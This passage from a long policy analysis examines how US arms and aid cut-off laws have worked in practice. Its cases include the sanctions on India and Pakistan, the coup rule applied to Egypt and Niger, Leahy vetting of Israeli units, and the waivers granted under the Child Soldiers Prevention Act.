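The drafting history strongly supports this second reading for the first five years. The president met the Pressler test five times, though he could not have met the Cranston-Glenn test. The claim about private assurances is harder to judge because its source is a newspaper essay. The dates fit it only loosely, since the certifications continued beyond the original six-year package and stopped partway through its successor. Both readings could be true. Under the clause, aid continued only as long as the president wanted to sign the certification, and Pakistan's nuclear programme may have changed less over that period than Washington's need for Pakistan did.

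### How far did the ban reach?

In 1992 officials and senators agreed that the Pressler amendment covered aid and sales by the US government, but they argued over whether it also covered commercial arms licences. If it did not, Pakistan could lose its F-16s and still buy American military equipment from private firms with its own money.

The argument for the narrow reading is that a government that licenses a sale does not itself sell anything. The argument against it is that the amendment restricted military equipment and technology as well as aid, and that parts bought from a company go into the same aircraft as parts bought from the Pentagon. The narrow reading seems to have had a lasting effect. The Carnegie Endowment's 2001 summary describes the amendment as ending "all government to government military sales" and does not mention commercial ones. In June 1998, nearly eight years after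 the cut-off began, the State Department published a notice revoking munitions export licences for Pakistan because of its nuclear tests. The notice may have been a formality, but there would have been few licences to revoke if the Pressler amendment had already stopped them all.

The Glenn amendment, under which the department acted in 1998, ruled out this argument by listing sales and export licences on separate lines. A drafter can extend a cut-off to commercial exports in one line, and omitting it may lead to a dispute like the one over the Pressler amendment.

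Congress narrowed the ban further with the Brown amendment, which both houses adopted in 1995 and which became law early in 1996. The amendment exempted most economic aid and, according to Anwar, gave some military relief to win Pakistan's help with peacekeeping and against terrorism and drug trafficking. By then the ban was notorious in Pakistan. William Perry, the US defence secretary, remarked that he had never visited another country where taxi drivers and schoolchildren knew an American law in detail.

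### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

India announced three underground nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. The tests triggered the Glenn amendment, which Congress had rewritten in 1994 and no president had ever invoked.

Its trigger is unusually clear. It applies when the president determines that a "non-nuclear-weapon state" has detonated or received a nuclear explosive device. Congress took its definition of such a state from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: any country that had not manufactured and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A device counts if it was designed to release more energy at once than a pound of TNT. India and Pakistan had both announced their tests publicly, so nobody had to weigh reports or look for a pattern. President Clinton made his determination on each country two days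 after its first explosions.

The penalties were broad. The United States had to:

- end foreign aid, except humanitarian help and food
- end arms sales, munitions export licences and military financing
- refuse government credits, guarantees and other financial assistance
- oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank
- forbid American banks to lend to the offending government, except for food purchases
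- block exports of specified goods and technology

The president could not waive any of these penalties on his own. He could delay them once, for up to 30 days of congressional session, and a delay would have allowed the Senate to fast-track a bill giving him waiver power. Clinton did not delay them. The amendment also contained no procedure for lifting the sanctions. India and Pakistan could not undo their tests, and the statute listed no other conditions they could meet. The State Department told the Senate that only new legislation could end the sanctions.

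Officials used discretion in carrying out the cut-offs. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, went ahead with deals it had already approved. The United States and the other members of the G8 group of large economies agreed to postpone development loans, except those for basic needs such as education and clean water. In June American officials were still planning an executive order to stop private bank loans. Regulators found this ban hard to apply because the Indian government was so involved in the country's banks. In July American officials announced that they would abstain on any International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan, and treated abstaining as enough to satisfy a duty to oppose.

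American farmers got relief first. Congress had exempted food from several of the penalties but not from the ban on government credits, which Pakistan used to buy American wheat. The Justice Department reportedly concluded that officials had no flexibility under the law. On 14 July, 45 days after the sanctions on Pakistan began, a new law exempted the Agriculture Department's credit programmes until September 1999. Pakistan was due to close a tender for 365,000 tonnes of wheat the next day, and American growers were able to bid. The new law also permanently exempted credits for medicine and private loans for fertiliser.

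Relief for the two governments took a little longer. Two laws named after Senator Sam Brownback let the president decide whether to grant it. The first, passed in October 1998, allowed him to waive the Symington and Pressler restrictions and most of the economic penalties for one year, but kept the Glenn amendment's bans on arms sales, munitions licences, military financing and sensitive exports. Clinton announced in November that he would use the waiver because both countries had made commitments about further testing. On 1 December he lifted the bans on private bank loans and military training, among other things, but waived US opposition to international loans only for Pakistan's rescue package.

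The second Brownback law, of October 1999, removed the time limit on waivers and let the president waive every penalty in the Symington, Glenn and Pressler amendments. To waive the military and export-control penalties, he had to certify that applying them would not serve US national security. If India or Pakistan tested again, its waivers would lapse. Congress also complained that export controls on nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organisations were too broad, and in March 2000 the Commerce Department removed 51 Indian organisations from its Entity List.

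Clinton used the new power two days after it became law. India regained export finance, investment insurance, military training and grants for elephant conservation, but Pakistan got only bank loans and farm credits. General Pervez Musharraf had overthrown Pakistan's elected government on 12 October, and a separate provision cut off aid to countries where the military removes an elected leader.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States waived most of its remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan. President George W. Bush waived the rest of the nuclear sanctions on 22 September, because Pakistan again bordered a war that mattered to the United States. The attacks may have changed little except the timing for India, since the administration was already planning in August to ease the sanctions on it, and 50 House members wrote in support on 5 September. They changed much more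 for Pakistan, which had external debts of $32 billion and was spending 60% of government revenue on debt service, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In October Congress let the president waive the coup sanctions on Pakistan too, and Frontline's *U.S. Legislation on Pakistan (1990-2004)* (2006) records that those waivers then became annual.

Grimmett reports that the US International Trade Commission found in 1999 that the 1998 sanctions had a relatively small effect on India and a larger one on Pakistan. The harm is difficult to measure, though, because the Commission could not cleanly separate the effects of the American measures from those of other countries' sanctions or the two governments' own economic policies.

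### Did recipients change course?

The cut-offs mostly failed to change the conduct that triggered them. Turkey stayed in Cyprus. Pakistan kept enriching uranium after 1979. By 1990 the US president would no longer certify that it had no nuclear device, and in 1998, after nearly eight years under the Pressler ban, it tested nuclear weapons. The 1998 sanctions may have had some effect, since India and Pakistan promised restraint on further testing and relief followed. But the promises required little of either country once it had completed its tests, and neither gave up its weapons.

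A government can refuse the one change that the law demands and still help the supplier on many other matters. While its aid was frozen, Pakistan sent 5,000 soldiers to the Gulf War coalition and 6,000 to Somalia, and in 1995 it helped to catch Ramzi Yousef, whom American prosecutors wanted for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

Three cases are too few to show whether arms and aid generally improve recipients' behaviour. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) tested this across many countries from 1990 to 2004. It measured cooperation with events data, which score governments' reported actions towards each other by how friendly or hostile they are. Its statistical models allowed for cooperation affecting aid, as well as aid possibly affecting cooperation, and for Washington not choosing recipients at random.

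They compared three theories. In the first, more aid produces more cooperation, and a donor can cut aid to punish defiance. In the second, recipients defy the donor to avoid looking like puppets. The third, which they call reverse leverage, holds that large aid flows indicate how much the donor needs the recipient, for instance for its bases or intelligence. Turkey, for example, may find another source of weapons more easily than the United States can find a replacement for Turkey.

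The results fit reverse leverage best. With some exceptions, more military aid went with less cooperation. Sullivan adds in her summary of the work, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, that governments with aid cooperated less than governments with none, and that increases in aid were less likely to win cooperation from formal allies. Washington also didn't use aid to reward or punish recipients. Aid often rose after a recipient became less cooperative and tended to fall after it became more cooperative.

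This is limited evidence about cut-offs, because the study measured general rises and falls in aid and cooperation, while a cut-off threatens to end transfers over one specific kind of conduct. The most relevant finding is about the United States. If defying Washington usually brings more aid, a recipient has good reason to doubt that a threatened cut-off will happen.

Later work has looked directly at abuses. In *Building Partner Capacity*, Sullivan, Rincon Alvarez and Marx (2024) assembled 32,008 records of US security aid from 2000 to 2019 and separated lethal aid (combat training, weapons and other material support) from the rest. They compared each country's average aid over five years with its later human rights scores, leaving out Afghanistan and Iraq. Their controls included earlier scores, wealth, population, recent conflict and alliance with the United States.

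Lethal aid was associated with worse treatment of citizens, while non-lethal aid had no clear relationship with it. The table shows the predicted scores for an otherwise typical country. The first index measures freedom from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment on a scale from 0 to 8, where 8 is best. The second measures state terror on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst.

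| Lethal aid over five years | Physical integrity rights | Political terror |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 2.40 |
| Median (about $27,500) | 4.5 | 2.60 |
| Maximum (almost $9.4 billion) | 3.8 | 2.94 |

Sullivan and her colleagues warn that they cannot claim the aid caused the abuse, and the large effect their model predicts for small sums is another reason for caution. More than a third of the predicted fall in the first index comes with the first $27,500, which would barely train a few officers and is unlikely to make an army noticeably more brutal. The model uses the logarithm of aid, which makes small sums count for a lot, and countries that receive any lethal aid probably differ from those that receive none in ways the controls miss.

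The type of programme seems to matter too. Sullivan and her colleagues report that a 2017 study of civil wars by Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell, *Military Aid and Human Rights*, found that more US security assistance overall was associated with fewer civilian deaths. But some individual programmes were associated with more atrocities, including Foreign Military Sales, the government-to-government channel. None of these studies compares recipients that faced a credible cut-off with recipients that did not, so they are better evidence on the effects of giving arms than on the effects of threatening to stop.

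### The cut-offs that never had to happen

A deeper problem with judging cut-offs by the cases in which they took effect is that successful threats never lead to a cut-off. Suppose that 20 governments would start a nuclear weapons programme if nothing deterred them. The threat of losing American aid and trade dissuades 15 of them, while the other five start one and continue despite the penalty. A researcher who counts only the penalties imposed will find five failures in five attempts, although the threat deterred 15 of the 20 governments.

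Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when laws like the Symington and Glenn amendments made the threat credible, but have failed to stop programmes already under way. In his account, governments that depended on the United States for trade and security had the most to fear and did not start programmes. Those that defied the threat were mainly regimes that depended little on the United States, which made sanctions look ineffective. He draws on data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

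India and Pakistan fit the first half of that argument. India had exploded its first device in 1974, before either amendment existed, and Pakistan's programme was also under way by then. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, makes the narrower claim that a credible threat of sanctions can halt a programme already running if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned. After 1981, Pakistan had little reason to think it had underestimated that chance, since Washington had waived the penalty within three years of imposing it.

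The second half of the argument is harder to prove because it concerns nuclear programmes that countries never started. Countries that depend on the United States for security also have less need of a bomb, since they can hope for American protection, and might have stayed non-nuclear without any threat of sanctions. Case studies may help by showing what leaders feared at the time, but South Korea and Taiwan are only two countries. Even so, reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book on the subject broadly accepted his account of selection as a strong contribution.

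A threat of this kind can also lose its force. A 2019 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, accepts that the laws of the 1970s made American threats credible, but argues that Washington has since punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Any cut-off without a route to restoration has this problem, as the Glenn amendment did in 1998.

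The selection argument is also harder to apply to human rights and misuse conditions than to nuclear ones. The Glenn amendment's explosion clause went unused for two decades before 1998, plausibly because it deterred tests. A government that tested a bomb could expect to be caught, and the law then gave the president almost no choice but to apply it. A government that shells a village can hope that no US official will make the finding that triggers a cut-off. If a human rights cut-off goes unused, recipients may have behaved well to avoid it or officials may have declined to apply it, and the count of cut-offs is the same in both cases.

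## How can a government avoid making the finding that triggers a cut-off?

Officials can prevent a cut-off from taking effect by never deciding whether its trigger has occurred. They then don't have to certify a waiver, explain it to Congress or vouch for the recipient's conduct. This is easiest where the statute leaves the finding to the executive and sets no deadline. The United States has done this after military coups, and critics accuse the State Department of doing it to shield Israeli units from the Leahy laws.

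### Egypt, Niger and the coup rule

Section 7008 of the annual foreign aid appropriations act bars the act's money from directly financing aid to a government if the military deposed a "duly elected" head of government or played a decisive role in a coup. Congress wrote the first version for El Salvador in 1984 and extended it to every country a year later, according to *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'État*.

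Section 7008 mostly stops military aid, while humanitarian, counter-narcotics and democracy programmes can continue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). The cut-off ends only when the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. But the section sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened and does not specify what form that decision must take.

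In July 2013 Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, amid mass protests, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The Obama administration said the law did not require it to decide whether this was a coup, and the State Department never issued a determination. From fiscal year 2014 Congress made aid to Egypt available, with conditions, "notwithstanding" other laws, so officials no longer needed to decide whether it was a coup.

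In other cases officials have argued about the wording of the law. When the Honduran army arrested and exiled the president in 2009, they accepted that this was a coup but denied that it was a "military coup", partly because the legislature and courts had endorsed it. When Niger's army ousted a president in 2010, the State Department noted that he had extended his rule extrajudicially, which suggested that he was no longer "duly elected". Officials suspended aid in both cases anyway. Because they had made no formal finding, the restoration test did not apply, and they could restart some programmes without waiting for an elected government.

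US officials were again slow to say "coup" when soldiers overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, in July 2023. Niger was an important partner against jihadist groups, and the United States had spent more than $100 million building a base there. Lawfare pointed out that the law depends on the facts, not on whether officials use the word. On that reading, the ban applied as soon as the army took power, but the people judging the facts worked for the administration that wanted to keep the aid. They eventually made the finding, and section 7008 has applied to Niger since 2023.

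By then Congress had softened the consequences of the finding. In fiscal year 2023, saying it wanted more consistency and transparency, it let the Secretary of State waive the ban for individual programmes by certifying that this served the national security interest. The reasoning is that officials will call a coup a coup more readily if doing so does not end every programme at once. Officials first used the waiver in 2024, to give maritime security aid to Gabon after a coup there. It is hard to attribute the finding on Niger to the waiver, though, because the executive had already applied the rule after coups in Mali, Burma, Guinea and Burkina Faso between 2020 and 2022.

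The finding did not preserve American influence in Niger, whose junta expelled US forces in 2024. According to Semafor's *US eyes rebuilding relations with West African juntas*, Washington had made continued support depend on limiting ties with Russia and Iran, which the junta found condescending. By March 2026 the Trump administration was courting the military governments of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso and was close to an intelligence-sharing deal with Mali. Nick Checker, head of the State Department's Africa bureau, said the outreach was "not an endorsement" of how those governments came to power.

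In September 2025 the coup rule was still in force for all three countries, but an intelligence deal may not need any of the money the rule covers. Alexander Noyes of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *Debatable* (Elimian 2026), supports talking to the juntas but wants a return to civilian rule before they get security assistance. Section 7008 already sets nearly the same condition for the aid it covers.

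### How officials vet a named unit

The Leahy laws ought to be less vulnerable to delay, because delay ordinarily stops the aid. Vetting starts when someone proposes a unit for training or equipment. The US embassy checks the unit against consular, political and human rights records, and State Department analysts in Washington usually review it further. The department also does this vetting for the Pentagon.

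Officials approve a unit if they find no credible information of a gross violation, and reject it if they agree that it should be barred. If they disagree, they "suspend" the unit, and it gets no aid in the meantime, according to former officials consulted for *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* (Keith and Uppal, 2025), written for the advocacy group Human Rights First. Josh Paul, a former State Department official, says a single objection is enough to block aid to most militaries, according to TRT World's *Classified US report finds 'many hundreds' of potential Israeli rights violations*.

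Suspension keeps aid from a suspected abuser, but the department does not have to publish the names of suspended units or even give them to Congress in confidence. By May 2025 it had publicly named only 113 barred units, although former officials told Keith and Uppal that thousands were ineligible. A government is under less pressure to prosecute anyone if nobody announces that its unit has lost aid.

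Vetting can also fail when the recipient gets no special treatment. A Salvadoran police unit reportedly kept its US aid despite documented extrajudicial killings in 2017, until El Salvador disbanded it in 2018. Several of its officers then joined a new unit that later also received US support.

### Weapons delivered in bulk

Officials cannot vet a unit in advance when the aid reaches its government in bulk. For example, American financing may buy artillery shells for a national stockpile from which any battalion can draw. Officials then have to trace a reported abuse to the unit responsible and add it to the list of barred units required by the 2022 amendment to the Leahy law. If they never finish the review, the list stays empty and the shells keep coming, whereas in ordinary vetting an unfinished review holds up the aid.

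By September 2024 the United States had 22 written agreements, including with Israel and Ukraine, in which recipients promised to respect the list, according to the State Department's inspector general (State OIG 2024). But the inspector general later found that the department had not given its staff full guidance or training on the new duties. Nearly half of US overseas posts had not answered the annual question of whether their host country received untraceable aid. Both later findings come from L'Antidiplomatico's *Aiuti militari Usa a Israele*, an Italian news summary of the inspector general's report.

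Keith and Uppal cite GAO figures for the main recipients of such aid. As of February 2025, the department had barred eleven units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel.

Even a complete list would work only if the recipient kept its promise, which is hard to check if the United States loses track of the equipment. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the share of weapons sent to Israel that were properly monitored fell from about 70% before October 2023 to 44% afterwards, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Improperly Tracked Over Half of US Military Aid for Israel* (2025). Better monitoring would help verify that the recipient had kept its promise, but it would not identify which units had committed abuses.

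### The separate procedure for Israel

Cases about Israeli units go to the Israel Leahy Vetting Forum, which both Republican and Democratic administrations have used. It involves more senior officials than ordinary vetting and takes longer. Truthout's *State Department Office Finds Hundreds of Possible Israeli Rights Violations* reports that it requires in-person meetings with some of them. According to Paul, the officials must also reach a consensus that a gross violation occurred. An Israeli battalion therefore remains eligible for aid if they disagree, whereas the same disagreement would suspend aid to a police station in Central America.

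In April 2024 the department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations, but that four had since remedied them. It reached these decisions several months after it received recommendations to bar the units, and only after press reports about the delay. It kept the fifth unit, the Netzah Yehuda battalion, eligible indefinitely while it discussed a remedy with Israel. In 2022 the battalion's soldiers had stopped Omar Assad, a Palestinian American, at a West Bank checkpoint, bound him and left him on the ground, where he died. Later in 2024 the department declared the battalion "remediated" too.

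The department can defend the first four decisions under the Leahy law's "effective steps" test for resuming aid. Whether Israel's steps were effective is a matter of judgement, and critics thought the department too generous. The interim decision on Netzah Yehuda is much harder to defend, because the department had found the violation but had not yet found effective steps. A unit does not stay eligible under the law while the two governments discuss what those steps might be.

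The war in Gaza added far more cases. In September 2025 the inspector general completed a classified review, which the Washington Post reported had found "many hundreds" of potential violations by Israeli units that would take "multiple years" to review. According to *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers* (McBrien, 2026), a report by the inspector general that became public in October 2026 found a backlog of more than 12 years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units that received US assistance.

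Charles Blaha oversaw Leahy reviews at the State Department until 2023. In *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"*, Blaha (2026) concludes from the inspector general's findings that the department has made an unlawful exception for Israel. According to L'Antidiplomatico's summary of the article, he also alleges that Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, refused to apply the law for fear of harming ceasefire talks. In June 2024 Blaha had complained that the department had never given Israel a list of ineligible units, which it can't compile without first finding units ineligible.

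A State Department official told the Washington Post that the department "is aware of and complies with its legal obligations". TRT World's *US senators press State Department to investigate Israeli rights violations in Gaza* reports that cases still under review in late 2025 included the killing of World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. According to Blaha, the department's only explanation for the lack of findings has been that investigations or reviews are continuing.

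The ban begins when the Secretary has credible information, and a government's efforts to punish offenders matter only for lifting it. Waiting for Israel's investigations before applying the ban therefore reverses the order in the statute. One could argue that senior officials should still wait, because Israel has its own military prosecutors and a wrong finding against a close ally at war would do serious damage. That might justify some months of caution in a difficult case, but a twelve-year backlog suggests that many cases will go stale.

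### Evidence that never arrives

Officials can also avoid a finding if the relevant information never reaches the people who would make it. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that an aide to the US ambassador in Jerusalem had held back embassy reports critical of Israel. One covered nine Palestinian Americans killed by settlers or Israeli security forces in the West Bank since 2022. It suggested that most of the investigations had made little progress and that nobody had been charged. Senators who had asked about the deaths instead got a letter promising to work with Israel to "ensure accountability", according to Common Dreams' *Top Huckabee Aide Covered Up Report on Killings of 9 Americans*.

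According to The New Republic's *Trump Official Hides Damning Report on Israel Killing Americans*, the aide also required messages from the embassy's Palestinian affairs section to go through him, and they fell from several a week to a few a month. The Times relied largely on unnamed officials, and killings by settlers fall outside the Leahy laws unless a security unit took part. But embassy reports of this kind are one way the department can learn about abuses by security units and whether anyone has punished them.

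The rules on misuse of American weapons have a similar weakness, because the State Department relies mainly on the Pentagon to spot incidents, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). The Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents in February 2025. The State Department also set up a process in 2023 for reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2025), eleven senators cited GAO's finding that the department had not completed an investigation of any of the hundreds of cases reported.

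The senators also noted that a Leahy finding does not require proof that a unit used an American weapon. Difficulty tracing a bomb fragment may delay a misuse case, but it does not justify delaying a decision on the unit.

### Proposals to force a decision

The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of a deadline for coup findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into a completed coup, but that delay or silence can signal acceptance. The warning about declaring too early applies to the first hours or days, when the old leader might still return, so a two-month deadline would largely avoid the problem.

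Deadlines are weak if nothing happens when officials miss them. Each year, the law gives the government thirty days after the appropriations act to report how it will divide its foreign aid. According to the Defense Security Cooperation University, the report took more than three months in 2011, and later reports were also late or never came. For the Leahy cases, a short deadline might also push reviewers to clear units for lack of time. The senators therefore asked what extra staff the State Department needed, and they also asked for timely decisions and the same process for every country.

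A duty to decide could fall on someone outside the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress or an independent third party should have a role in coup findings. An outside panel would have less reason to protect relations with the recipient. But it would depend on the executive for classified evidence, and a president would probably object to letting it decide a question of foreign policy.

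The strongest proposal is to suspend aid automatically if officials fail to act. Section 502B already contains a limited version, described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights*. If Congress requests a human rights statement on a country and the State Department does not produce it within 30 days, security assistance to that country must stop until the department sends the statement. The department can comply even with a statement that avoids a conclusion. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless objected to the provision on constitutional grounds in 1989.

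A broader default would also make delay useful to the recipient's opponents. If every allegation set a deadline, they could file hundreds and stop an ally's weapons in the middle of a war. Requiring credible evidence would reduce that risk, as would limiting the penalty to one unit. For example, if the department had not resolved a credible case against an Israeli battalion within six months, it could put that battalion on the barred list while shipments to the rest of the army continued. Officials already apply such a default to most other units when they disagree, and this change would extend it to bulk aid, although Israel would still have to keep the weapons from the battalion.

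Keith and Uppal instead propose that both departments publish how many units they review, reject and suspend each year. They also want the State Department to name barred units on a fixed schedule and give reasons. Publishing reasons could expose the people who reported an abuse, so an exception for sensitive sources would have to remain. The annual figures would show Congress how many cases were waiting, though they would not compel anyone to decide a case.

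## How do waivers work, and what do they do to a condition?

Transfers may continue even after officials find that a cut-off applies, because many of these laws let the president or a cabinet secretary waive the penalty. To grant a waiver, that official has to admit that the ban applies and take responsibility for lifting it. Waivers otherwise differ in the standard they have to meet, who may sign them, how long they last, what the signer must tell Congress, and whether they can release some of the aid while the rest stays blocked.

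### The five features compared

The table applies these features to three laws. The Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 stops some military aid and arms licences for governments whose forces recruit or use children. Section 620H of the Foreign Assistance Act applies to governments that arm terrorist states, and section 620I of the same Act applies to governments that block American humanitarian aid.

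| | Child Soldiers Prevention Act | Section 620H | Section 620I |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | "in the national interest", and the government is taking steps against the abuse | "important to the national interests" | "in the national security interest" |
| **Who may sign** | President or a delegate | President or a delegate | President or a delegate |
| **How long it lasts** | One fiscal year, because the ban follows a yearly list | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
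| **Explanation to Congress** | Up to 45 days afterwards | At least 15 days before committing the money, with the amount | Beforehand, with reasons |
| **Coverage** | All or some of the banned transfers | The aid described in the report | Any aid to the country |

Section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act, which covers transactions with countries that support international terrorism, has a stricter waiver standard than any of these. The transaction must be "essential to the national security interests" of the United States. A president could defend a sale as in the national interest because it keeps an American factory open, but that argument would not make the sale essential to national security.

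The president also judges whether a transfer meets the standard, so a stricter adjective in that standard may change little except how the justification is worded. In the 1990s President Clinton used the waiver in the humanitarian-aid rule to continue aid to Turkey, which was obstructing American relief for neighbouring Armenia.

Congress can also require a finding about the recipient. In 2019 it began to require, for each child soldiers waiver, a certification that the government is "taking effective and continuing steps to address the problem". President Biden's waivers of September 2024, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2024), included that certification for seven countries. One was Russia, whose waiver covered only commercial licences connected with the International Space Station. Biden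 presumably wanted to protect work on the station, not to vouch for the Russian army. Congress could have written an exception for the station. Without one, Biden certified Russia in the same sentence as Somalia and Yemen, which makes the certification hard to trust.

Statutes usually give the president the power to waive a condition, but presidents delegate it. The State Department issued the child soldiers waivers for fiscal year 2026 under authority the president delegated in August 2025 (Federal Register, 2026). Delegation gives the decision to the department that manages relations with the recipient, and the department's waivers probably attract less attention than the president's.

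When a waiver expires, someone must decide whether to renew it. A government that stays on the child soldiers list needs a new waiver every year, whereas a waiver under section 620H or 620I can continue without renewal. For India and Pakistan, Congress first allowed waivers for one year and then removed the time limit.

Members of Congress can still object to a waiver if they learn of it 15 days before the government commits the money, but if they learn of it 45 days after the president grants it, the recipient's soldiers may already be in training.

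A waiver can cover only part of a ban, so the president can allow some kinds of assistance and still block others. For fiscal year 2025, Biden allowed the Central African Republic to receive military training but not peacekeeping aid. Libya could receive both and could also buy transport aircraft and their parts from American companies, but the ban on commercial licences for other weapons mostly remained.

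### The child soldiers ban in practice

The Child Soldiers Prevention Act offers unusually good evidence on waivers because the State Department must publish a list every year of governments whose armed forces, police or allied militias recruited or used children. For the fiscal year starting the following 1 October, those governments lose American military financing, training, surplus equipment and some peacekeeping aid, and companies cannot get licences to sell them military equipment. The ban does not mention weapons that a government buys from the US government with its own money.

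| Fiscal year | Countries listed | Waived in full or part | No waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 2022 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2023 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| 2025 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The Washington Times (2012) names the four countries that had waivers in the first year, and the list comes from *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, a five-year review by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The 2020 figures are from Antiwar.com's *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers to Countries Violating Anti-Child Soldier* (2019). Those for 2021 and 2022 come from the Congressional Research Service (2020) and its 2022 update. The 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, republished the count of 17 countries for 2025. Biden at first granted seven waivers that year, and President Trump added Turkey in August 2025, according to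 PolicyRisk's *US Certifies Turkey's Child Soldier Progress to Unlock Aid*.

Presidents have granted full waivers since October 2022, although the table suggests they became stricter that month. Biden then waived the ban for only five of 12 countries, and only in part, according to the Congressional Research Service. Common Dreams (2022) welcomed this as the first round without a full waiver. Egypt received a full waiver a year later, and Ethiopia and Libya received them for fiscal year 2026.

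The last column also makes the law look harsher than it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023) notes that countries without a waiver are often those for which the US government had planned little or no relevant aid. By 20 April 2023, waivers had released more than $57 million for the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Yemen. The US government had planned no aid that year for the other eight listed countries, which included all seven without a waiver, so refusing waivers to those seven withheld no aid.

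The dollar value of the waivers is a better measure than their number. According to the Stimson Center's *Data and Trends*, presidents waived the ban for more than $7 billion in arms sales and military aid over 14 years, about 97% of everything the law covered. The law blocked the remaining sum, roughly $220 million. Of this, $90 million was peacekeeping money for Syria (Stimson Center, 2023), and the US government was at odds with the Syrian government for other reasons throughout that period.

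Fletcher and Stohl, in *Waiving Away the Problem*, put the waived share at about 94% under Obama, 97% in Trump's first term and roughly 99% for the part of Biden's term they could count. All of Biden's waivers came after Congress added the certification about effective steps, so that requirement does not seem to have reduced the share.

These totals are approximate. The Stimson Center (2026) counts commercial sales at the value the State Department authorised, which can exceed the value of what companies deliver. The department's own figures are much lower, partly because it reports in the middle of the fiscal year and misses later spending. For fiscal year 2020, it had counted just over $17 million by mid-April, according to the Congressional Research Service. But no plausible correction to the 97% figure would show that the ban usually held.

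By 2022 Somalia had received waivers for ten years in a row, which allowed over $2 billion in military aid, according to Common Dreams. In 2021 the UN documented 135 cases of child recruitment by Somalia's army and police.

The State Department missed both of its legal deadlines for fiscal year 2026. The list was due by the end of June 2025 but came out on 19 February 2026, according to the Stimson Center. The waivers were due by the end of September but appeared in the Federal Register on 6 March. For the first four and a half months of the fiscal year, there was therefore no new list of governments under the ban. The State Department then waived the ban in full for Ethiopia and Libya, in part for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia, Yemen and Syria, and for Russia's Space Station licences. Syria had received no waiver in Biden's last round, a few months before rebels overthrew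 Bashar al-Assad.

The next list was also late. It came out on 11 October 2026, ten days after its restrictions were due to start, according to Naija News' *US Blacklists Nigeria Over Child Soldiers, Threatens To Cut Military Support* (2026). allAfrica's *Nigeria* gives the full list of 14 countries, which includes Nigeria but no longer includes Libya or Syria.

### Egypt's military grant

Egypt receives $1.3 billion a year from the United States, and Congress has made about a quarter of that sum, $320 million in military financing, conditional on human rights. In 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the condition on the whole $320 million, according to the Associated Press' *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid* (2026). This allowed him to release the money without relying on a certification that Egypt had met the condition.

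In a letter to lawmakers, Rubio cited Egypt's "helpful role" in the war with Iran, in which it had mediated. The Biden administration, when it issued a waiver in September 2024, cited Egypt's help in efforts to end the war in Gaza. Both may be good reasons to keep Egypt friendly, but neither concerns torture or arbitrary arrest, which the State Department has reported there. If Egypt can earn the waiver through diplomacy, the condition gives it little reason to change how it treats prisoners. Even without any waiver, Egypt would still have received $980 million.

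### What an expected waiver does to the threat

A recipient that is weighing up an abuse has to guess whether officials will find it and whether the president will then waive the penalty. In a simple model, the cut-off deters the recipient if:

> chance of a finding × chance of no waiver × loss > gain from the abuse

Suppose a government could win a border war faster by shelling towns, and values the faster win at $60 million. Losing American arms would cost it $400 million, and it thinks there is a 50% chance of a finding against it. These numbers are invented. The table shows how the result changes with the waivers the government expects.

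| What the government expects | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver is possible | 0.5 × 1 × $400 million = $200 million | Yes |
| A 90% chance of a full waiver | 0.5 × 0.1 × $400 million = $20 million | No |
| A partial waiver that always withholds a third | 0.5 × 1 × $133 million = $67 million | Yes, narrowly |

An expected waiver rate of 90% cuts the expected loss by nine-tenths, to a third of what the government gains from the shelling. The threat stops deterring the government once the rate reaches 70%. At 90%, better investigations would not restore deterrence, because even if a finding were certain, the expected loss would rise only to $40 million. The penalty would have to be worth more than $1.2 billion to the recipient, three times its original size. In this example, a smaller penalty that the president reliably imposes deters better than a large one that he nearly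 always waives.

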